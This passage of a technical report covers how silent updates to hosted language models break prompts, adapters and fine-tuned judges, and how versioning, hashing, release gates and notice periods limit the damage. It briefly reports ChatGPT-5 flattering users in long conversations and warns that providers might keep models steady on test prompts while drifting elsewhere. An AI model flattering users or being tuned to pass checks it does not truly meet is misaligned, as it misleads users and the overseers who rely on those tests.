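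Some of the failures caused errors. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned its output in the wrong format or added remarks such as "could not find", which made the next part of the program stop. Others could easily have gone unnoticed without the tests. The newer models mistook a column called `TIMES_LATE` for a time, and GPT-4.1 left out the sorting that a phrase like "over time" implies, but a query without the sorting still runs and returns data.

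The old prompts left many rules unstated, and the old model inferred them. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 warned that the model follows instructions more closely and infers unstated rules less. As in the fragile base class problem, the prompts relied on behaviour that nobody had promised. After Tripathi and colleagues spelled out the rules, all the tests passed on GPT-4.1.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual trial of the same programming prompts on several Claude models, also found format errors. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in unrequested objects. Output changed the most on prompts for structured data, while database and login functions were stable.

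Many developers probably don't rewrite their prompts when they change models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications switched models after one was retired. The typical application that used only prompts changed two files and six lines, which is enough to replace the model name but not to revise a prompt much. Applications with a fine-tuned model changed 14 files and 693 lines.

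There is also evidence that prompts tuned for one model work fairly well on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts that software had tuned for one model on chess puzzles with other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reported a similar experiment on a language-reasoning test, in which a borrowed prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average and left about 90% of individual answers unchanged. However, both experiments compare a model with a borrowed prompt to the same model without it. They show that tuned prompts seldom do much harm on other models, but not that an application will behave as it did on its old model.

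### Detecting unannounced changes

Developers who use an alias at least know that the model may change. Providers don't release the weights, so outsiders have to run tests to find out whether models also change under names that look fixed.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to do it. Before a model writes a word, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and some providers will return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. The numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because a server processes each request together with whatever else arrives at that moment. So the researchers averaged 24 replies at a time and compared each batch with the next:

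**S = the average, over all tokens, of |ā₁ − ā₂|**

Here ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's average log probabilities in the earlier and later batches. The researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint (one model as served by one provider).

Over more than four months, the researchers followed 189 endpoints at ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the original files are public. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six. They asked four of the providers what had happened. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

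Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so the sample isn't representative. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that only one of them appears. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found changes that lasted at least four days in 8 of them.

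These methods are designed to be sensitive. In laboratory tests, both could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may not alter any answer a user would care about. The number of changes they detect therefore doesn't show how many applications broke. *You've Changed* (2025) statistically compares large samples of generated text, which is closer to what users see but requires much more text.

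### What pinning can stop

The methods also can't tell why an endpoint changed, and the reason determines whether pinning would have helped. There are three main possibilities:

| Cause | Documented case | Does pinning stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| **New weights behind an alias** | `deepseek-chat`, ten releases in nineteen months | Yes, if the provider offers a snapshot |
| **A versioned name redirected to another model** | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at Together AI, January 2026 | No |
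| **Changed software around the same weights** | Faults in Anthropic's systems, 2025 | No |

One of the eight changes was a redirection. On January 29, 2026, according to its changelog, the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a later-generation model twice the size. A developer who had pinned version 0.3 got the new model anyway. Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq, another host, also automatically redirects requests for old names to newer models.

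Providers redirect requests to help developers, since the alternative is usually to retire the model and let requests fail. But redirection makes the break silent. The application keeps running, and its developer finds out only by reading the changelog or testing the answers. Because Mistral's weights are public, a developer could have avoided this by running a private copy, cloning the model instead of delegating to it.

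Software faults can do as much damage as new weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites Anthropic's postmortem of infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. They reached customers who had pinned a snapshot, as did OpenAI's image-encoding fault a year later. The same paper mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered standing instructions. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the other.

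Hosts also differ in how they run a model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Hosts may store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and only Together AI, of the seven hosts surveyed, disclosed the precision for each model. Replicate comes closest to guaranteeing that a model stays the same. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check later that the same version is still running.

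In other cases nobody outside the company knows the cause. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of how ChatGPT-5 behaves in long conversations, for example whether it flatters users or pushes back. In August 2025 the model available to developers showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was about the reverse. Another team had run the August test, so a difference in method could explain the change, but this is less likely because GPT-4o scored about the same in both months. OpenAI can point the model name used in the tests at new versions, so the obvious explanation is that it did so between August and October.

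A change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to explain, because Anthropic documents that name as a snapshot with fixed weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) ran the same 768 trials in June and again about seven weeks later, in August. At the lowest thinking setting, the model's visible reasoning fell from 279 characters to none. Its bias toward whichever option came first fell by about half, and it began to refuse two questions about veterinary care. Another bias stayed the same to three decimal places. This is a guess, but new safety filters or a different rule for when the model reasons could explain part of this without any change to the weights.

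Some reports of silent changes rest on weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, which passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the infrastructure may have silently changed, but a single different answer is just as likely to be chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that none of the earlier drift studies it reviews states how small a change its measurements could detect.

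### AI judges and the models they grade

A system can also depend on a model that it isn't built on. Many developers use a fine-tuned model as a judge, which reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. If a provider updates the model that writes the answers, the judge has to grade a kind of answer that wasn't in its training data. Pinning the judge doesn't help, because its weights and base haven't changed.

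Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effect with difficult mathematics problems. They used answers from an older, weaker group of models, such as Qwen2-7B and Gemma 2, and from a newer, stronger group, such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The judges learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of good and bad verdicts. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer by the same model. A judge saw each pair in both orders and scored a point only if it picked the right answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on problems that weren't in the training data.

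| Judge | Answers to grade | No training | Trained on older answers | Trained on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | Older | 30.8 | 39.4 | 39.6 |
| | Newer | 27.8 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| **Ministral-8B** | Older | 33.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| | Newer | 29.1 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| **Mistral-24B** | Older | 40.8 | 68.6 | 66.3 |
| | Newer | 38.0 | 65.4 | 69.7 |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 3.4 points on average. The untrained judges also lost 3.5 points, so outdated training can't account for all of the drop. Newer answers seem to be harder for any judge to grade, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes look more convincing.

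A fairer measure of ageing compares judges trained on older and newer answers by testing both on the same newer answers. The judges trained on newer answers did better by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points. With other training methods their advantage ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points, and on a broader test of knowledge it was somewhat smaller but always present. An old judge therefore still works on a new model's answers, but not as well as one trained on newer answers.

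Judges had less trouble going from newer answers to older ones. On older answers, the two smaller judges trained on newer ones did as well as those trained on older ones, or slightly better. The largest did 2.3 points worse, although according to the paper's abstract, DPO consistently improves performance in this direction. In most of these cases, someone who has to grade both kinds of answer would do best to train the judge on newer ones.

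Singh and colleagues also tried training the old judges a little further on newer answers. On new problems, this raised accuracy on newer answers by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and left it unchanged for Ministral-8B. All three remained well behind the judges trained on newer answers from the start.

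## What versioning and testing practice would contain the damage?

A developer has to notice a change before retraining an outdated judge or repairing a broken prompt, and must still have the old answers to measure the damage. Most of the practices that help come from ordinary software development, where developers have dealt with other people's updates for decades.

| Practice | Failure it stops | Failure it leaves |
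|---|---|---|
| **Names that never change their weights** | New weights behind a familiar name | Changed software around the weights, and retirement |
| **Pinning by content hash** | Any swap of files, announced or not | The same two, if someone else runs the model |
| **Recording the base in the adapter and checking it** | An old adapter running unnoticed on new weights | The adapter stops working, even after a harmless update |
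| **Version numbers that signal breaking changes** | Surprise at changes the maintainer knows to be risky | Breaks the maintainer didn't foresee |
| **Release notes** | Long searches for the cause of a fault | Breaks in applications whose owners don't read them |
| **Notice of retirement** | A sudden outage | The move to another model |
| **Keeping the data and recipe** | Being unable to refit | Negative flips in the refitted model |

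### Fixed names and hashes

Pinning a prompt to a snapshot usually just means typing a longer model name, but only five of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey documented a name that customers could pin. The insurer also has to trust the provider to keep the weights behind that name the same. Each reply includes a model name, but the provider's software fills it in, and none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm it. Minimizing randomness or fixing the random seed doesn't help, because these settings only reduce variation within one snapshot.

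Published safety tests are hard to match to a snapshot for the same reason. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Developers call `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report doesn't link that name to either set of results. Of the nine providers, only Anthropic named a fixed snapshot that customers could call, and some of its figures were the highest from several internal versions.

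Anyone who holds the model's files can do better by recording their hashes, since changing a single weight changes the hash. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) shows how little work this takes. An appendix lists fifteen models, each with its Hugging Face folder, numerical format, download date and the first seven characters of the exact version's identifier (`22c9fc8` for `unsloth/Qwen3-4B-GGUF`). Other researchers can use the identifier to fetch the same files even if the folder's owner has since uploaded new ones.

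Developers can't download a model if its owner has deleted the repository. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models, and 95 of their repositories became inaccessible before the study ended. That is only about 0.2%, but a company whose product depends on a hosted model should keep its own copy.

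A hash identifies a file but doesn't show who made it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends digital signatures for model files, so that users can verify their origin. Signatures help against tampering but do little against a bad update, because a developer can sign that too.

With a hosted model, the customer needs the host to publish the hash. Replicate does, and keeps earlier versions available under their hashes so that customers can go back to them. But a hash of the weights wouldn't have revealed the 2025 faults in Anthropic's systems, because the weights hadn't changed.

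### Checking the base before loading an adapter

An adapter's file can include the hash of its base model, and the program that loads the adapter can compare it with the model in memory. In outline:

```python
def load_adapter(adapter, base):
    if hash_of(base.weights) not in adapter.accepted_bases:
        raise ValueError("Test this adapter on the new base first")
    return attach(adapter, base)
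```

This check produces a visible error where the adapter would otherwise break silently. Apple's compatibility check did the same, but accepted only one base model per adapter. The check above accepts any base on a list, which starts with the one used in training. If the adapter passes its tests on an updated base, its owner adds that base's hash to the list and doesn't have to retrain the adapter. If it fails, it can't be used with the new base until its owner retrains it.

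Most published models already identify their base in some way. Of the models that Ajibode and colleagues studied, 98% had a configuration file with this information. But the check requires the base's exact version as well as its name. Publishers and users also disagree about how much the base matters. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 developers who use them. When choosing a model, 49% of the publishers but only 25% of the users considered disclosure of its base critical. The two groups also disagreed about where this information belongs.

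Fewer than a third of either group traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent, though these percentages are rough because fewer than 6% of the people invited took part. This matters if the parent is itself an adapter that loads its base by name, because new weights two levels up can then change the behaviour of everything below. If the parent is a complete set of fine-tuned weights, a change to the grandparent can't affect it.

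### Do version numbers keep their promises?

Semantic versioning is a convention for using version numbers to warn developers of incompatible changes. In version 2.10.0 of a library (a collection of code for other programs to use), 2 is the major number, 10 the minor number and 0 the patch number. Maintainers raise the major number for changes that may break existing programs, the minor number for compatible additions, and the patch number for bug fixes. A developer can then let a program automatically accept every new version below 3.0.0.

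The developer who made `Bag` faster would have raised only the patch number, in good faith. Every program that used a `CountingBag` and accepted patches automatically would then have stopped counting.

*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) checked 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries and found that 83.4% followed semantic versioning. Major releases inflate that figure a little, because they are allowed to contain breaking changes. Among the other releases, 20.1% contained a breaking change, though the yearly share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. The breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the programs that used the libraries, mostly because the other programs never called the changed code.

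*I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) found that breaking changes in minor and patch releases affected 11.7% of the packages that depended on others in npm, the main collection of JavaScript libraries. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) found that 86.3% of upgrades in the Go language followed semantic versioning, but breaking changes might still affect a third of the programs that used the libraries. The studies used different methods, so the figures don't show which language's maintainers are more careful.

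Ochoa and colleagues also counted only changes that prevent a compiled program from connecting to the library, such as a deleted method, so they would not have counted the revised `Bag`. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study in which 68.1% of the changes that npm maintainers had marked as breaking were changes of behaviour. Silent breaks are probably more common than this figure suggests, since maintainers can mark only the breaks they know about.

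*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies and compares 43 techniques for detecting or analysing breaking changes. The techniques were accurate for changes such as deleted or renamed methods, but caught only some changes in behaviour. The review concludes that maintainers systematically violate semantic versioning, and that users delay upgrades as a result.

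A version number therefore records what a maintainer believes about a change. A library's maintainer is usually right, because they can read the changed lines and work out what they do, but a base model's developer has no such lines to read. Most of the Java programs used only the unchanged parts of their libraries, but customers of a base model can't hope to do the same, because new weights may alter any answer.

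### Version numbers on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, most models have no version number to misread. Ajibode and colleagues found a version in the names of only 3,471 of the 52,227 models, or 6.6%. Meanwhile, the models' folders had accumulated 524,419 changes to files containing weights. These were about 41% of all file changes. (The study's abstract can be read as saying that 41% of weight changes went unannounced, but the figure is the share of all changes that involved weight files.)

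The count of weight-file changes presumably includes first uploads and file-format conversions, which don't produce a different model. Many developers publish a new version in a new folder, which protects anyone who loads the old one. But a program that loads `main` may still get new weights under the same model name.

Where model names included versions, new major versions came with about 31 changes on average and minor ones with about 10, but the kinds of change didn't differ significantly. Ajibode and colleagues suspect that developers often choose between major and minor numbers arbitrarily.

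Following only a model's GitHub page, where its makers often keep the related code, is a poor way to learn about new weights. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) compares GitHub with Hugging Face and finds that the most common kinds of change differ between the two sites and shift as a model matures.

### What would a breaking change be?

In a library with good documentation, a change is breaking if it stops a program that followed the documentation from working. Base models have no documentation of that kind, so a breaking change has to be defined by its effect on the systems built on them.

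Every change to a base model's weights should count as a breaking change for adapters. The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 halved some old adapters' scores and raised others'. If an adapter's owner couldn't have predicted this from tests on the old base, the provider, who has never seen the adapter, couldn't have either.

Treating every release as breaking is bearable as long as "breaking" means that the owner has to test the adapter, not retrain it. The rule could cause many false alarms. In the Mistral experiments by Khan and colleagues, old adapters worked about as well on the new base as newly trained ones. If every release is labelled breaking, the label also no longer distinguishes between releases, and people may learn to ignore it. But a false alarm leads to only one unneeded round of tests, while a missed break may send claims to the wrong desk for months.

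The same rule would be too strict for prompts. New weights nearly always change some answers, so nearly every update would count as breaking for every customer, including the many whose applications improve. A prompt's owner has to measure the effect instead. An update breaks a prompt if the next program can no longer read the output, or if the negative flips in some category exceed a limit that the owner set beforehand. The same update can therefore be breaking for one customer and harmless for another, so a provider's version number can't show which customers it will break.

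A provider could still use the version number to report what it changed. In 4.2.7, for example, the first number might stand for the layers and vocabulary, the second for the weights and the third for the software around them. If the first number changed, old adapters probably wouldn't load, and if the second changed, their owners would have to test them. Prompts would need testing after a change to any of the three, though perhaps only briefly after a change to the third.

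Abraham and Bucknall make a similar proposal for deciding when a provider must disclose a change. They suggest three triggers:

- **Capability.** A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, leads to a full re-evaluation.
- **Drift.** If answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold, the provider updates its documentation.
- **Components.** Any change to standing instructions, safety filters, tokenizers or the rules for routing requests goes into a public log within a fixed time.

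The third would help developers most, because it needs no threshold and no agreement about which behaviour matters. The other two depend on numbers that Abraham and Bucknall offer only as illustrations. They also warn that providers might learn to keep their models steady on the test prompts while the models drift on everything else.

Current release notes fall well short of this. Eight of the nine providers in the survey published them, mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four described changes in the behaviour of existing versions (the paper's text and its scores disagree), two flagged changes relevant to safety, and two offered the notes in machine-readable form. With good notes, the insurer would still have to work out which claims were affected, but it would know when to check and could avoid spending a week searching its own code for a fault that isn't there.

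### A release gate

A release gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one. OpenAI advises customers who have to change models to run representative requests on both and compare the outputs, delay and cost. To catch silent breaks, the insurer also has to compare the answers case by case and decide in advance how many cases the new model can get wrong that the old one got right.

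Suppose it has 1,200 old claims with known right answers. The old sorter gets 1,000 of them right. The new one corrects 60 of the other 200 but misplaces 16 that used to be right, so accuracy rises from 83.3% to 87.0%. By category, the formerly right claims look like this:

| Category | Formerly right | Negative flips | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
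| **Storm** | 400 | 5 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3% | Pass |
| **Water** | 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 3% | Pass |
| **Theft** | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 7.9% | 3% | Fail |
| **Injury** | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 1% | Too few claims |
| **All** | 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 3% | Pass |

The total passes comfortably, and average accuracy improves by almost four points, but the new sorter missorts nearly one in twenty of the theft claims that the old one handled correctly. In the average, gains on other claims offset these errors, but those gains don't help the customers whose claims are missorted. The average also gives every claim the same weight, whereas the insurer set a stricter limit for injury claims because a delay there could do more harm.

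The injury result may look odd, since not one claim flipped. But a hundred claims can't show that the true rate is below 1%. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in n cases is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If the true flip rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean run of 300 is still just about compatible with that rate. The 95% upper bound after a clean run is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives 3% for the hundred injury claims. To bring that down to 1%, the insurer needs about 200 more injury claims, all without a flip, before it can approve the update for that category.

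Each flip that does appear makes the required test larger:

| Negative flips seen | Upper bound with 300 cases | Cases needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.0% | 300 |
| **1** | 1.6% | 475 |
| **2** | 2.1% | 630 |
| **5** | 3.5% | 1,050 |

These approximations are good for rates this low. They also show why a small test set can't measure many categories precisely. If 300 claims are split evenly among six categories, each has 50, and finding no failures in those 50 gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate.

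The gain in accuracy needs the same scrutiny. In the insurer's first test, of only 100 claims, the new system corrected fifteen of the old system's errors and made ten new ones. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time. Although the ten new errors were real, the rise from 80 to 85 correct claims was therefore weak evidence that the new system was better.

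The calculation assumes the cases are independent. Three hundred claims from one storm in one town, all with the same form letter attached, may contain little more information than a handful of them. The cases should also resemble current work, because a test set of last year's claims can miss a fault that affects a new kind of policy.

If the model's answers vary from run to run, the insurer should also run the old sorter twice and compare the results. Suppose the two runs differ on 2% of the claims previously sorted correctly, and the old and new sorters differ on 5%. Then about 3% is due to the update, and a limit of 1% is unrealistic for this task because the old sorter's own variation exceeds it. If another model grades the answers, it has to stay the same throughout, or a change in the grader will look like a change in the sorter.

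If the update fails only on theft claims, the insurer can still move everything else to the new snapshot. It could keep theft claims on the old snapshot for now or have staff check them by hand. It could also rewrite the prompt, but it would then need to test the new version on theft claims it hasn't used before, because a team that tries twenty prompts on the same 200 claims will probably find one that passes by luck.

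The full gate is too slow and expensive to run every hour, but the methods for detecting unannounced changes are cheap enough. Chauvin and colleagues report that their log-probability test costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods. The insurer could run this test every hour and, when it detects a change, run the full gate to find out whether the change matters.

The insurer should keep its test cases and old answers in its own files, because a vendor may close its testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and interface for running such tests to close on November 30, 2026, and directed customers to another product. It scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close the same day.

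### Sharing tests

A small company may never collect 300 examples of each category. Users of ordinary libraries have the same problem, and *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) suggests that they pool their tests. Its prototype, Pin-Freshener, runs the tests of other programs that use the same library with both the old and the new version. Adding the tests of one to five other programs covered 35% to 100% more of the library's code than one program's tests alone. For over 3,000 programs whose upgrade would have removed a security fault, at least five borrowed test suites passed.

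Developers who build on a model could share test prompts and expected answers with each other, or let the provider run them before each release. Another developer's test is weaker evidence for a model than for a library, because two prompts to the same model may depend on quite different behaviour, whereas two programs that call `addAll` run the same lines of code. Many test cases also contain private data, such as insurance claims, which makes them harder to share.

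The providers' terms may be another obstacle. Six of the nine sets of terms that Abraham and Bucknall surveyed had clauses that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Such clauses are probably not aimed at a customer that tests its own product before an upgrade, but they might be aimed at a public table of which updates broke which applications. Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect good-faith testing for research, audits or public oversight.

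### The price of pinning

When an update fails the gate, the obvious response is to stay on the old version, but that also keeps the old version's faults. Vikram and colleagues examined programs that used the 500 most popular libraries in Maven, the main collection for Java. Over 60% contained stale pins, meaning a newer compatible version of a library was already available when the developers released the program. Some of the pinned versions were more than a year old.

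About 10% of the possible upgrades would have reduced the number of known security faults, and only 3% would have added new ones. In 2017 attackers stole the data of over 140 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a fault in the Apache Struts library, even though a repaired version had been available for more than two months.

A pinned model has fewer faults of this kind, since its weights are numbers rather than a program an attacker can take over directly. But it keeps its mistakes, outdated knowledge and vulnerability to manipulation.

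A newer snapshot isn't always better, though. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, developers objected to OpenAI's plan to retire `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20`, a model that reads text aloud. They reported that they still needed it because the newer snapshot, from December 2025, didn't follow instructions properly. OpenAI evidently relented for a while, since the July shutdown date passed and its list in mid-November gave a shutdown date of January 6, 2027, for both snapshots.

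Hosted models differ most from libraries in how long a developer can keep an old version. A Java developer can keep a stale library for decades, but a pin to a hosted model expires when the provider retires the model, so pinning only postpones the need to test a newer version. The delay is useful if the developer uses it to compare the two versions. If they do nothing until the last week, they face the same update with less time, and perhaps several generations of changes at once.

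### How much notice do providers give?

Policies on retirement vary widely, even within one company:

| Provider and type of model | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI, generally available models** | 6 months' notice |
| **OpenAI, specialised variants and image models** | 3 months' notice |
| **OpenAI, preview models** | Possibly as little as 2 weeks' notice |
| **Anthropic, publicly released models** | 60 days' notice |
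| **Microsoft, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini** | 1 year of use after training ends |

A developer shouldn't plan on having OpenAI's full six months, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and its arrangements for fine-tuned ones are more generous. davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, explains that for the GPT-4.1 family training ends when the base model retires, and existing fine-tuned versions keep running for another year. Fine-tuned GPT-4o models will run until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks longer than at OpenAI. (The post also gives September 31, 2026, as the earliest date on which GPT-4o training may end, although September has 30 days.)

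With an extra year, a customer can run the old and new systems side by side on current work and require the new one to pass a proper test before switching. But few of OpenAI's customers could have moved to Microsoft in time, because Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for GPT-4o fine-tuning after March 31, 2026, and OpenAI didn't announce its wind-down until May 7. Customers who moved would also have had to train again, since their weights stay with OpenAI.

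Customers of ordinary models can sometimes use a model for longer by switching hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service, and offered one of Cohere's models for eleven months longer than Cohere did. The new host may use different filters or numerical precision, so customers still need to test the switch.

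A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sends emails, but the developer who registered the account may have left the company. When a program retrieves OpenAI's list of available models, each entry may now also include a `shutdown_date` field. The insurer could check this field every night for the models it uses and raise an alarm 90 days before a shutdown. The field is optional, so its absence doesn't guarantee that a model will stay.

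Such a field should also be less error-prone than the emails. OpenAI's email about its 2026 shutdowns wrongly included a model for text search, according to the first post in *Deprecation notice*. The email also listed the alias `gpt-4-turbo` without the snapshot behind it, so readers had to guess whether both would be shut down. One participant rebuilt the whole schedule by hand as a machine-readable table, with separate dates for fine-tuned versions.

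The owner of a fine-tuned model should store everything needed to refit it before any upstream change is announced, because notice is of little use without those materials. Only 15.6% of the public model releases that Ajibode and colleagues examined included any information about their training data, and about 2% linked to its source. If the maker of a model released without this information stops updating it, people who built on it can't repeat its training on a new base. If they kept a copy of the old model, they could still use it to label stored inputs, as in UpgradeBench.

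### What must providers tell developers in the EU?

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of general-purpose models to write documentation for developers who build on those models, keep it up to date and make it available. The documentation must give these developers a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the most powerful, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

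A voluntary code fills in some details. Its *Transparency Chapter*, read here in the Future of Life Institute's copy, commits signatories to updating the documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model. They must keep the old documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale. If a developer needs more information to integrate the model, signatories should normally provide it within 14 days.

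Under the form attached to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers get the model's name, a list of its public versions and, if it derives from another general-purpose model, that model's name and version. Only the authorities get evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash, even though an adapter's owner needs this hash to check the base model before loading.

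According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, a provider's later changes to its own model never legally create a new model and are instead part of the existing model's lifecycle. The duty to keep the documentation current therefore continues after an update, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that it lasts throughout the lifecycle.

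But neither Article 53 nor the code's documentation measures sets a notice period for updates or retirements. They also don't require the provider to keep old weights available or report how many answers changed. A provider could move an alias to new weights, revise a description of general abilities, and meet its duty without the insurer learning that theft claims are being misrouted.

The insurer itself has few duties under these rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which an adapter never approaches. Even then, it has to document only its own modification. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the rules mean. The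 Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who should carry the burden?

One argument for placing responsibility upstream is that the provider decides when the weights change, knows what it changed and can keep the old version running. Another is that a little work upstream can save a great deal downstream. The 52,227 models that Ajibode and colleagues studied derived from only 299 base models, and the fifteen most popular of these accounted for 86%. People who enforce "don't break the web" reason the same way, since renaming one array method was far easier than repairing an unknown number of old sites.

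The argument for placing it downstream is that only the insurer has the claims, knows the right answers and can judge which mistakes are expensive. A provider that tried to protect every customer's prompt could hardly release anything, because almost any improvement changes somebody's answers. It would also have to keep many old models running, which would raise prices for everyone else.

These arguments are mostly about different tasks. Only the provider can supply fixed names, published hashes, a log of component changes and early notice, and doing so takes little effort. The insurer can't shift its tests to the provider, because even if it gave OpenAI its thousand claims, it would still have to decide how many lost theft claims are too many.

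The main dispute is over how long the old model should stay available, because the gate depends on it and keeping it running costs money. Six months seems a reasonable minimum for a model that businesses have built on, if the provider keeps to it, and Microsoft evidently finds a year affordable for some fine-tuned models. Customers who need longer could pay for it themselves. OpenAI already says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, though they have to ask its sales team. That puts the cost on the people who benefit, but a small firm with one fine-tuned model probably can't afford its own server.
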